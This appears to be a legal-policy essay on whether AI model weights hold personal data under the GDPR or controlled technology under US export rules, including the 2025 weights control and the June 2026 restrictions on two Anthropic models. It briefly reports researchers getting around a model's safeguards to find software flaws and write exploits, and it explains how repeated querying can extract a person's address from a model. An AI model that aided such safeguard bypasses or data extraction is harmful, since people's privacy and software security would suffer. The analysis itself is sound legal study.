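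The same weights file might therefore be personal data for a developer that has the training data and a team of specialists, but anonymous for a bakery that uses the model to write advertisements. But if the bakery is reasonably likely to pass the file to someone who may be able to identify people in it, it is personal data for the bakery too. A developer that publishes its weights would struggle to argue that they are anonymous because the typical user lacks the skill to extract anything.

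The draft also weakens Hamburg's point about unlawful attacks. Regulators can normally assume that people obey the law, but the EDPB says evidence of a concrete risk can overturn that assumption. A contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition, so a licence that forbids users to extract personal data does not by itself make a model anonymous. The Board also expects AI agents to make identifying people cheaper.

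A model's output about a person may also be correct even if the model holds no information about them. If it outputs that Connor likes green because green is a popular colour, we can't tell from that whether Connor was in the training data. The EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the data being tested, one of them made without Connor's records. If the conclusion can be drawn only from the version made with his records, it came from his data. The filtering experiments on hazardous biology used the same kind of comparison.

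### An address that appears once in a million tries

Suppose a chatbot gives the correct address once in every million answers, on average, when asked where Mia Müller lives. At the price the Hamburg commissioner cites, a million queries cost about $8 and have a 63% chance of producing the address at least once. Three million cost $24 and raise the chance to 95%.

Hamburg's view is that the weights are not personal data, even if the model gave the right address half the time, because the argument about tokens does not depend on how often the model is right. An answer that contains the address is personal data, so the company running the chatbot has to handle it as such.

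In the EDPB's view, the low cost counts against the developer, but the searcher also has to know which of the million answers is right. In a similar example from the EDPB's draft guidelines, someone correctly works out one employee's salary from a large dataset but can only guess whose salary it is, and the EDPB does not count this as identification. If the chatbot produces Mia's real address no more often than each of thousands of wrong ones, the model is probably anonymous with respect to her address.

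But suppose the searcher knows that Mia lives in a town with 50,000 addresses, and that the model outputs each wrong address once in a billion tries. After ten million queries, which cost $80, the right address will have come up about ten times, and almost certainly no other address in the town will have come up more than twice. With an open-weight model, the searcher can instead calculate the probability of each address directly, as researchers do when they measure extraction probability. Mia's address will be a thousand times more probable than any other in the town. The model now seems to contain her personal data, although it still outputs her address only once in a million tries.

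The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a position between these two. Its *Language models with and without personal data* argues that the prompt is the means of identification, and that whether anyone is reasonably likely to use it depends on the application. A company that uses the model only to summarise invoices is unlikely to ask for Mia's address ten million times, but a people-search service might.

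The EDPB's test is also strict because one identifiable person is enough. If part of a dataset is personal and the holder doesn't treat the parts separately, the EDPB considers the whole dataset to contain personal data. Nobody can separate Mia's part of a weights file from the rest, so one woman's address could bring the entire file under the GDPR. In copyright law, by contrast, a model may be a copy of one novel and not another. Large chatbots readily answer questions about politicians and celebrities, so few of them seem likely to pass the test.

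### Unlawful training and the proposed EU reform

If a developer trained its model on personal data unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase the data. The EDPB says regulators can also order it to erase the model if no narrower remedy is possible and the measure is proportionate, though they should consider alternatives such as retraining. If the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training may make later use unlawful too, so other companies should check where the data came from before they adopt the model. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier violation does not make later use unlawful.

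In draft guidelines on collecting training data from the web, the EDPB (2026) mentions measures to limit memorization and regurgitation as useful safeguards. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) points out that the Board also concedes that developers can't currently easily make a model unlearn things, but doesn't always adjust its requirements to reflect this.

Lawmakers may change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EDPB and the EDPS, the supervisor for the EU's own institutions, strongly urged lawmakers to reject that change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize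 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the member states also want the GDPR to explicitly let developers rely on a "legitimate interest" to train models on personal data without consent. They would tolerate leftover sensitive data, such as health records, if the developer did not collect it deliberately. A developer that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A company with a closed-weight model could try to do this with filters. If the rule covers data left in the weights, an open-weight developer would find this much harder, because publishing the weights gives them to third parties. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

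### Deletion orders in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models without deciding what the models contain. In 2019, it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users, to delete "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that data, as Mintz (2024) reports. Rebecca Slaughter, then a commissioner, said this power came from the FTC's authority to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law".

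The 2021 order against Everalbum shows the reasoning more clearly. The FTC alleged that the company, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about when facial recognition was switched on and had broken a promise to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*. It had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with improperly obtained material.

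In a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He contrasted the FTC's order with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion. As the JOLT Digest explains, those companies could keep the algorithms they had built with the data. A company may find a fine worth paying if it can keep a valuable model, so the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete its model.

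The order also required Everalbum to delete "face embeddings", which Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* describes as data, such as a string of numbers, derived from an image of a person's face. These plainly hold information about individuals. The company had to delete the models because it had built them with wrongly obtained photos, whether or not they held any such information. The same rule would let a company keep a model that had memorized a photo, if the photo had been properly obtained. Destruction under copyright law, by contrast, depends on whether something is an infringing copy or an article used to make one.

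The FTC imposed the same remedy in March 2022 in a children's privacy case against Kurbo (Hutson and Winters, 2022, *America's Next "Stop Model!"*). In 2023 it brought similar cases against Amazon's Ring, over videos from home security cameras, and an education company that had collected young children's data, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement*. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that the remedy's use has since spread beyond models built on unlawfully collected data, which makes a deletion order even weaker evidence of what was in the weights.

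## How export-control definitions apply to weights

A defence contractor breaks US export rules if it emails controlled drawings to a customer in Brazil without a licence, even if the customer never opens the attachment. The definitions in those rules determine whether sending the weights of a model trained on the drawings would also be a violation, but officials wrote these definitions with drawings, manuals and conversations in mind.

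Just Security reported that neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, December 2025) was still urging both departments to explain how the rules apply to people who test models for biological risks. The definitions of "technology" and "technical data" in force in August 2026 do not mention weights. A company in doubt can ask Commerce to classify its product, or ask State for a formal decision on whether the ITAR cover it. Commerce has also acted more directly, through a 2025 rule on weights and a 2026 letter to Anthropic.

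### The definitions

The EAR definitions below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the EAR. The ITAR definition comes from *Technical data* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. SIPRI quotes the matching terms from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on which military and dual-use items to control.

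| Rules | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| EAR | Technology | "Information necessary for the" development, production or use of an item, or for operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing it |
| EAR | Software | "one or more 'programs' or 'microprograms' fixed in any tangible medium of expression" |
| EAR | Required | The portion of technology or software "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" |
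| ITAR | Technical data | Information, other than software, "required for the design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation, repair, testing" of defence articles, or for maintaining or modifying them; also software "directly related to defense articles", certain classified information, and inventions under a secrecy order |
| Wassenaar | Technology | "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product" |
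| Wassenaar | Required | Needed "for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of a listed item |
| Wassenaar | Controlled software | Software on the list by name, or "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item |

The EAR also list forms that technology can take, including "blueprints, drawings, photographs, plans, diagrams, models, formulae, tables". The neighbouring words suggest that "models" means scale and mathematical models, not AI. The date supports this reading, since Commerce revised its definition of technology in June 2016, according to the Federal Register (2016), more than six years before ChatGPT appeared. The ITAR similarly cover "models, mockups or other items that reveal technical data" (CustomsMobile, an unofficial copy of the regulations), which would include a full-size mock-up of a cockpit.

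The EAR list is only a set of examples, though, and technology can take "any tangible or intangible form". Weights can't escape the definition just because they are numbers. They have to hold the right kind of information, and the definitions suggest five questions for deciding whether they do and whether anyone has exported it:

1. Is the information already public?
2. Does it relate to an item on a control list?
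3. Is it "required" for whatever puts that item on the list?
4. If not, does a rule about weapons-related end uses apply anyway?
5. Has anyone sent the weights abroad, or revealed the information to a foreign person?

### What counts as public

The EAR do not cover unclassified technology that has been published, meaning made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists open websites, public libraries and conferences open to the interested public as ways to publish technology. The EAR also exclude the contents of published patents, what universities teach in catalogue courses, and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

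The ITAR exclude information in the "public domain", a narrower concept. The definition lists eight ways information can enter the public domain, including through bookshops, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, and public release approved by the responsible government department. It does not mention websites. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* nevertheless counts websites that have no access controls. However, Export Law Blog reports that the State Department once held that pictures on the internet were not in the public domain.

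The two regimes also differ on who may make information public. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* explains that under the EAR, anyone not bound by a restriction such as a non-disclosure agreement may do so. Under the ITAR, information becomes public only by a listed route or with the State Department's explicit permission. A missile manual leaked onto a web forum could therefore remain controlled technical data even after it enters the training data of many models.

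The ITAR also exclude "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools", colleges and universities. This exclusion covers high-school chemistry, even if a clever reader could derive something hazardous from it.

If a developer posts unclassified weights that anyone may download and share, and the ITAR don't cover them, the weights seem to count as published and so to be excluded from the EAR, whatever they contain. Weights that a developer keeps private don't qualify for this exclusion. The EAR would then restrict a model that anyone can copy less than one that nobody outside the company has seen, which is an odd result for a rule meant to keep information from spreading.

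Commerce has already closed this gap for certain files used to make firearms. A file that is ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer stays under the EAR even if someone posts it for the public to download. As of August 2026, the same section had no such exception for weights.

### Listed items and "required" information

Controls on technology attach to particular items, so a model contains controlled technology only if it contains technology for a particular item, such as a kind of gyroscope or a toxin. The US lists name thousands of these items, and other countries' lists overlap heavily with them because governments agree on many entries in groups such as Wassenaar. The European Union's November 2025 update, for example, drew on the Wassenaar list of December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Most items not on Commerce's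 list are still subject to the EAR, but exporters often don't need a licence for them.

The EAR's definition of "required" includes an example about a hypothetical product, X, which is on the list only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer using methods A, B and C can reach at most 399 MHz, but adding D and E lets it reach 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though the manufacturer also needs A, B and C to build the listed version.

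This excludes much of what a model can explain. A model that can explain only A, B and C, however well, holds nothing required for product X. If it can also supply D and E correctly, and neither is public, it holds required technology. Faulty instructions wouldn't enable anyone to reach 400 MHz. The ITAR also use the word "required" but don't define it, so it is less clear that this reasoning applies to military equipment.

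The EAR definition covers only the portion of a technology that is peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. With a paper manual, a company can take out the pages on D and E and send the rest. Nobody knows how to do this reliably with weights, because a fact may not be stored in a single place and unlearning often only hides it. An agency that found D and E in a model would have to either treat the entire file as controlled or admit that it couldn't identify the controlled part, and the definitions don't specify which.

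A developer might argue instead that weights are software. Weights fit the EAR definition poorly, because a "program" is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" and weights are numbers that such instructions use. The ITAR definition of software is looser and includes "algorithms". If weights are software, the question is usually whether the developer specially designed them for a listed item, and the developer of a general-purpose model has a good argument that it did not. Under the EAR, software is not specially designed if the company developed it with no particular product or type of product in mind and documents from the time show this. Being usable for a bad purpose is also not enough. The EAR give the example of a garage-door opener, which could in principle send a signal to an explosive charge but lacks the properties that put detonating equipment on the list.

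### End uses, exports and releases

A model can need a licence even if it contains no controlled information. SIPRI explains that "catch-all" rules cover unlisted software and technology intended for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. The EAR also restrict what Americans may do worldwide to support such weapons programmes. These rules depend on what the exporter knows about the user, so they can apply without anyone examining the weights. For example, an ordinary translation model could need a licence if its developer knows that a nuclear-weapons programme wants it.

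Without a catch-all, it matters what somebody has done with the information. Under the ITAR, sending a defence article out of the United States "in any manner" is an export, and defence articles include "technical data recorded or stored in any physical form". If weights hold technical data, copying them to a server in another country is therefore an export, even if no one there prompts the model.

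Inside the United States, a deemed export usually involves a release, in which a foreign person learns information through conversation, reading, or "visual or other inspection" of an item that reveals it. Prompting a model could plausibly count as "other inspection". If a French engineer in California has a weights file on her laptop and uses it only to tidy up her emails, no controlled information has been revealed to her. But the ITAR also cover "otherwise transferring" technical data to a foreign person, so giving her the file might count as an export if the file contains such data.

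The label also affects her employer. The EAR's deemed-export rule covers technology and source code. If the weights are technology, giving them to her may require a licence. If they are software but not source code, the rule doesn't apply, although sending them to France could still be an export.

The two regimes also determine nationality differently. The EAR use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR include every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. A release to a Canadian who used to be an Iranian citizen is therefore an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and Iran under the ITAR.

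### Two invented cases

Suppose a company in Seattle trains a general model on public web pages, keeps the weights private, and wants to copy them to a data centre in Singapore. Suppose also that a defence contractor in Ohio fine-tunes an open-weight model on its controlled drawings of a listed item, so that its engineers can ask the model questions instead of searching through files.

| Question | General model in Seattle | Contractor's model in Ohio |
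|---|---|---|
| Is the information public? | Mostly, under the EAR; less certainly under the ITAR | No |
| Is there a listed item? | None in particular | Yes, the item in the drawings |
| Is the information required for it? | Probably not, unless the model can supply accurate details that nobody has published | Yes, if people can get the details back out of the weights |
| Does an end-use rule apply? | Only if the company knows of, or the government warns it about, a weapons-related use | It makes little difference |
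| Has anyone sent or revealed it? | The company sends the file, but probably nothing controlled with it | Yes, if the file goes abroad or the model answers a foreign person's question about the item |

The Seattle company is probably fine, but it can't be certain. The web pages it used for training may include leaked military documents, and the model may have memorized parts of them. The model may also be able to combine public facts into an unpublished method. To rule this out for every listed item, the company would have to test the model on thousands of them, with experts who know the controlled answers.

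The contractor's case is closer to the ordinary use of the rules. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* says that weights may be controlled if they reflect the characteristics of a controlled system, and that the informational content matters rather than the file type. This is one law firm's opinion, but it follows naturally from the definitions.

The contractor can check what its model learned by asking it and the original open-weight model, which the contractor still has, the same questions. If only the fine-tuned version gives a dimension or a tolerance from the drawings, that information must have come from them and now be in the weights. If neither version gives it, the information may still be in the weights. A careful contractor would treat the file like the drawings in either case.

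Controlling military training data and the models derived from it is therefore more workable than controlling all capable models. Friling Law notes that a dataset can be technical data if it encodes the performance of listed weapons or simulations of controlled missions. SIPRI adds that many arms producers collect and label their own training data, which makes it easier to tell whether a model built on it is "required" technology or specially designed software. The government can already identify many of these companies. But these controls would not address a general model that has learned something hazardous from the open web.

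### Answers that nobody has published

The Just Security article that reported the Law Reform Institute's tests argues that a model's answers can be subject to export controls even if the developer used only public training data. It gives three reasons, some stronger than others.

The best argument for controlling weights is that a model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contains. If nobody has published the combination, the exclusions for public information don't apply to it. This reading of the rules seems right. An engineer who works out an unpublished method from library books has also created new technology, and her employer may need a licence to send it abroad. It is less clear how often models do this. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* couldn't reconstruct the biology removed from their training data, though they were small. An answer that only puts published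 steps in a sensible order may also add nothing that is "peculiarly responsible" for a listed item's performance.

Just Security also points out that the ITAR lists the ways information can enter the public domain, and much of the web may not qualify under any of them. The text supports this reading. But if open web pages don't count as public domain, a search engine that shows a page containing technical data to a reader in Germany may also be exporting that data, and so may the website's owner. The State Department might hesitate to adopt a reading with that result.

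The remaining reason, that an answer only one user sees isn't a publication, is true but matters only for new information. The exclusions apply to information, not to particular copies of it. A published fact remains published when a model repeats it to one user, just as the contents of a published book remain public when a librarian photocopies a page for one reader.

Just Security concludes that when a model's answer is controlled, the exporter is normally the company that built the model and gave the user access, because that company decides who can use the model and what safeguards to add. Civil liability is strict, so the company could still be liable even if a user tricked the model. The company can't reliably check each answer, because classification can take an expert hours and depends on the user's nationality, which the user can lie about. It also can't block every topic on the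 control lists without making the model useless for ordinary engineering.

None of this shows that the weights contain the information before anyone prompts the model for it. An engineer who could work out a controlled method isn't carrying a controlled document when she flies to Germany, but she exports technology if she explains the method to someone there. A closed-weight model's answers to users abroad can also be treated as exports, because each one leaves the developer's servers and crosses a border.

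With an open-weight model, the user in Germany runs the model on his own computer, so only the weights cross the border, not the answer. To regulate that case, the government has to treat the weights themselves as technology or control them for some other reason. Just Security leaves aside open-weight models, but whether the weights contain the information matters most for these models.

### SIPRI's reading and a British one

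In an analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann writes that the Wassenaar definition of technology could "conceivably include" fully trained models. He thinks it is difficult to decide when a model is "required" for a listed item or specially designed for one, and suggests looking for evidence of intention at each stage of development. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely meet the "required" test, even if the finished model does. Training data often provides more evidence of intention, because people usually select, label and structure it for a purpose.

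Intention is a sensible guide for a targeting model, but it works poorly for hazardous knowledge in a chatbot, because a model can learn things its developer never intended, as the Seattle company's model did with gyroscopes. Brockmann acknowledges that the approach has limits and can't replace an ordinary assessment of the item. He also warns that controls on all widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. He wants governments to publish their interpretations and to consider new list entries for particularly sensitive AI technologies, with technical thresholds that exporters can check.

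Enforcement would be difficult even with clear definitions, because a weights file crosses a border as network traffic rather than in a crate that customs officers can open. SIPRI notes that authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to prove such transfers, and that some researchers may not realise they are exporters.

The British definition of technology is nearly identical to Wassenaar's. Azman (2025), a barrister, reports in *Owning the Code, Losing Control* that lawyers still debate whether trained weights are "specific information". Azman argues that they are, because they hold what someone needs to use the model or reproduce its function.

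Weights are necessary for running their own model, but that alone does not make them controlled technology. Unless the model is itself a listed item, the legal question is whether the weights hold information necessary for some *other* item that is on the list. The weights file for a chess program, for example, holds everything needed to reproduce the program but nothing about missiles. Azman's more careful statement is that a model is controlled technology only if it meets a listed specification itself or conveys information needed for controlled items.

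Azman agrees with Just Security that new results aren't exempt from export controls just because the inputs were public. In one of Azman's hypothetical examples, a research consortium trains a model on public papers to find heat-resistant alloys for spacecraft and clean-energy turbines, and the model also identifies a material that can withstand rocket exhaust. The British authorities require a licence before the consortium can send the model to an overseas manufacturer. This goes further than Just Security because the licence is required for the model itself, not just for the answer. The example would be more convincing if Azman explained whether the model had stored the material's composition or could only work it out again when asked.

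In Azman's view, most AI models don't currently need a British export licence. But an exporter would need one for an unlisted model if it knew or had reason to believe that a customer might use the model in connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

### The encryption rule

Both US regimes let companies send and store controlled information in encrypted form without treating this as an export. The State Department created its version in December 2019, so that companies could move unclassified technical data through foreign communications networks, as the Federal Register (2019) explains. Under eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, the data must meet several conditions:

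- It is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US government standard, or is at least comparable in strength to a 128-bit version of a widely used cipher called AES.
- Nobody intentionally sends it to a person in certain prohibited countries or stores it there, and it does not come from one of them.

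A foreign person who can access the encrypted file has not received a release. However, the ITAR treat decryption keys, passwords and network access codes as "access information", and giving a foreign person such information requires the same permission as giving them the data it unlocks.

This rule applies to a weights file as it does to any other file, so the Ohio contractor could encrypt its model and store it on a server in Germany. To run the model, however, the server would ordinarily have to decrypt the weights, and under the ITAR, using a key to decrypt technical data outside the United States is a release. If the weights contain the contents of the drawings, the contractor would need permission to run the model there, even if only its American employees ever used it.

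### Analysis: are weights encrypted, readable or neither?

Encryption protects a stolen drawing because the thief doesn't have the key, but unencrypted weights have no key, so somebody who steals the contractor's model can load it into free software and start asking questions. A prompt doesn't work like a key, because it isn't secret and many different wordings may get the same answer. A developer might still argue that sending the weights reveals nothing, since a person who opens the file sees only meaningless numbers. If that were enough, a company could avoid export control by training a model on its drawings and sending the model instead.

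Weights aren't much like a readable document either. An engineer who opens a drawing can see everything in it, but a model gives her only answers to the questions she thinks to ask. Some of those answers are wrong, and she may not be able to tell which. This difference can almost disappear for memorized text. If a model reproduces a whole manual when given its opening line, its weights are, for practical purposes, a copy of the manual.

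For facts, the best test seems to be what a capable person could learn from the file. As with Mia Müller's address, a person could recover a dimension from the contractor's model even if the model rarely gets it right, as long as the correct value stands out from the wrong ones when the question is repeated. If the model gives one wrong value more often than the correct one, repeating the question won't help unless there is another way to check the answers.

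The ITAR's old phrase about "items that reveal technical data" fits model weights better than either comparison. A mock-up can reveal a design without containing a written word, and whether it does depends on what people can learn by examining it. The phrase fits less well when the model has to work out an answer that was in none of its training data. The model is then more like the engineer on the plane, and the existing definitions of an export don't clearly cover her ability to work something out.

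### Testing for biological risks

Export controls that might keep hazardous biological information from people who would misuse it also apply to people who test whether a model can produce it. Bloomfield and his co-authors, two of whom work at the Law Reform Institute, explain that testers write prompts about dangerous pathogens and toxins, record the model's answers and discuss the results. The prompts, the answers and the report may all contain controlled information. Confidential test results generally can't qualify as published information.

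Many of the best specialists are not American. If a US tester in Washington sends results to a British colleague in Palo Alto, she may have made an export to the United Kingdom. A licence can take a month or more, but AI companies often want to finish their tests within weeks. The companies can delay the release, leave foreign experts out, or take the legal risk.

The obstacles are much greater under the ITAR. The EAR require no licence for sending some biological technology to members of the Australia Group, countries that cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons, and this covers many foreign testers. The ITAR exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. However, either department can give a company permission that lasts several years, so it needn't apply again before each conversation.

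The EAR may restrict even an all-American testing team, because they forbid Americans to provide unlicensed services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this rule should not apply to a tester who gets a model to describe part of that process in order to prevent such weapons. They want the Commerce Department to confirm this, because a researcher who fears prison may avoid asking the model the hardest questions.

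In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues propose similar exemptions, but only for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept audits. They also want quicker decisions on testing licences.

Besides testing, everyday use of a model inside a company may also cause export-control problems. Just Security notes that AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and that their internal models may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. A foreign employee who asks such a model an ordinary engineering question might receive controlled information, which would be a deemed export. Universities and defence companies already handle similar risks with "technology control plans",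 which set out who may see what. An AI company's plan would include logging how employees use its internal models.

Bloomfield and colleagues don't want to abolish the controls, since the threat of liability also gives companies a reason to test what controlled information a model can produce before making it public. A company might be responsible for every controlled answer its public model gives to a foreign user. At present, however, the same rules can make this testing harder.

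## US controls placed directly on models and on access to them

To apply the ordinary export definitions, a company has to work out what information its weights hold, and no test can establish that completely. In January 2025 the Commerce Department avoided this difficulty by adding the weights of some models to its control list as a separate item. The entry covered models based on how much computing power the developer had used to train them, regardless of whether they could explain how to build a controlled gyroscope.

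### A control based on computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, included an entry covering the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) was 4E091, in which the "E" places the entry under technology.

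The Bureau called computing power "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". It relied on research showing that models of a given design tend to perform better when developers train them with more operations. It said it would consider better measures if they appeared. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total number of operations, but collecting and selecting the training data did not.

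In explaining the rule, the officials gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which might give non-experts the instructions and troubleshooting advice they need to make a weapon. But whether the entry covered a model did not depend on such data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token of text. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained with and without hazardous biology therefore took about 2 × 10²² operations each, over 4,000 times fewer than the threshold, so the entry would have covered none of them. If a company had repeated the experiment with closed models at 10²⁶ operations, the entry would have applied equally to all of them, including those trained without the hazardous biology.

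Open-weight models were exempt. The Bureau knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Safety researchers and small translation companies, for example, depend on published weights. A company could also fine-tune a published model and keep the result private without the entry applying to it, as long as the extra training stayed below a limit of at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

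That limit was generous. Suppose the defence contractor in Ohio fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on drawings and manuals that come to 10 million tokens. This takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly five million times below the limit. The contractor's model is about as clear a case as one could invent of weights that hold controlled information, and 4E091 would not have applied to it. (The ordinary controls on the drawings' contents still might.)

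The Bureau also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, because an adversary could download the open one instead. The threshold would rise whenever anyone released a more capable open-weight model, and a closed model could then become exempt without any change to its weights.

For the models it covered, the rule required a licence to send the weights to any country, and the Bureau intended to refuse licences for most destinations. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 partner jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, were exempt if they met certain security conditions. They could then receive weights without a licence almost anywhere outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. The Seattle company that wanted to copy its model to its own data centre in Singapore could probably have done so without a licence. Its foreign employees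 could also have worked with the weights.

The rule placed no new restrictions on people who used a model through an app or a programming interface. The Bureau was worried about the weights themselves, because someone who has them can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and a terrorist group that obtained them once might keep the model's full abilities permanently.

### Twenty-two months on the books

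No exporter had to comply with the weights control. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department wrote that it had "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release and "initiated" one in the PDF. It later said the regulation would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished a new one.

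A year later, 4E091 was still in the Code. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined whether Commerce should have told Congress about its announcement. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before the rule takes effect, so that Congress has a chance to overturn it. Commerce argued that it had only described how it would use its enforcement staff. GAO disagreed, because the department had suspended licensing and reporting duties for everyone the regulation covered. It concluded that the promise not to enforce the regulation was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

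GAO did not treat the planned rescission the same way, because Commerce had not yet carried it out. GAO's decision also did not lead Commerce to start enforcing the control. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) still described the rule as unenforced but formally in place, with a repeal planned by the end of September.

The repeal came on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that Commerce removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, but kept the worldwide reach of a related rule on foreign-made chips. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists other provisions on weights that were removed, including the definition of "model weights" and a rule that had extended the control to weights trained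 abroad with American chip technology. The US control list no longer has an entry for model weights.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

By then, Commerce had used a different power to restrict two models directly. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic at first considered its Mythos model too dangerous for public release and gave access only to the US government and a few dozen trusted companies. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which the firm describes as essentially Mythos with added safeguards.

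An executive order of 2 June had just set up a voluntary system in which developers could show powerful models to the government before release, for a review of up to 30 days. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic gave the government an early look at its model and worked with officials on the risks.

On 12 June Commerce sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice that imposes a licence requirement on one named company. Commerce has long used such letters, including some sent to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about products bound for China. The government doesn't publish them, and they usually concern particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, according to another Just Security article.

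This letter was far broader. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, although the 2025 rule had exempted such employees. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

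Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had got around the safeguards and could use the model to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said that other models could do the same things. A security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive. A single source also reported that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. The letter was still not public when Hoefer wrote on 15 June.

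On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic said these partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted.

If Fable was Mythos with more safeguards, Commerce had released the more dangerous version first. That order makes more sense if the department was mainly worried about who would use the model rather than what the weights contained, because Mythos was going to a short list of vetted organisations and Fable was for the general public.

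Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported the next day that Anthropic was expected to restore both services.

### The legal grounds and the missing item

Commerce relied on two provisions. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets it require a licence for a particular export when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

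An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the military-intelligence provision covers a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals generally. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but says a worldwide requirement on this basis has no precedent. Commerce might reply that any foreign user could pass access on to Russian intelligence, but an American user could do the same, and the letter did not restrict Americans.

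Mayer Brown's other objection is more directly relevant to what models contain. Technology under the EAR has to relate to some item, but Commerce did not say which item the models were required for. In the product X example, this would be like controlling a manual without naming either the product or the methods that let it reach 400 MHz.

The 2025 rule did not raise this problem in the same way, because it listed the weights themselves as a controlled item. Commerce never enforced that entry and did not rely on it in June. According to Mayer Brown, the June action would be the first time the department had treated a whole AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

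Commerce could try to avoid the objection by calling the models software. The military-intelligence provision covers any item subject to the EAR, and software can be subject to the EAR even if it contains no information about anything else. But Anthropic's foreign users never received the software. They typed prompts and got answers, while the weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled.

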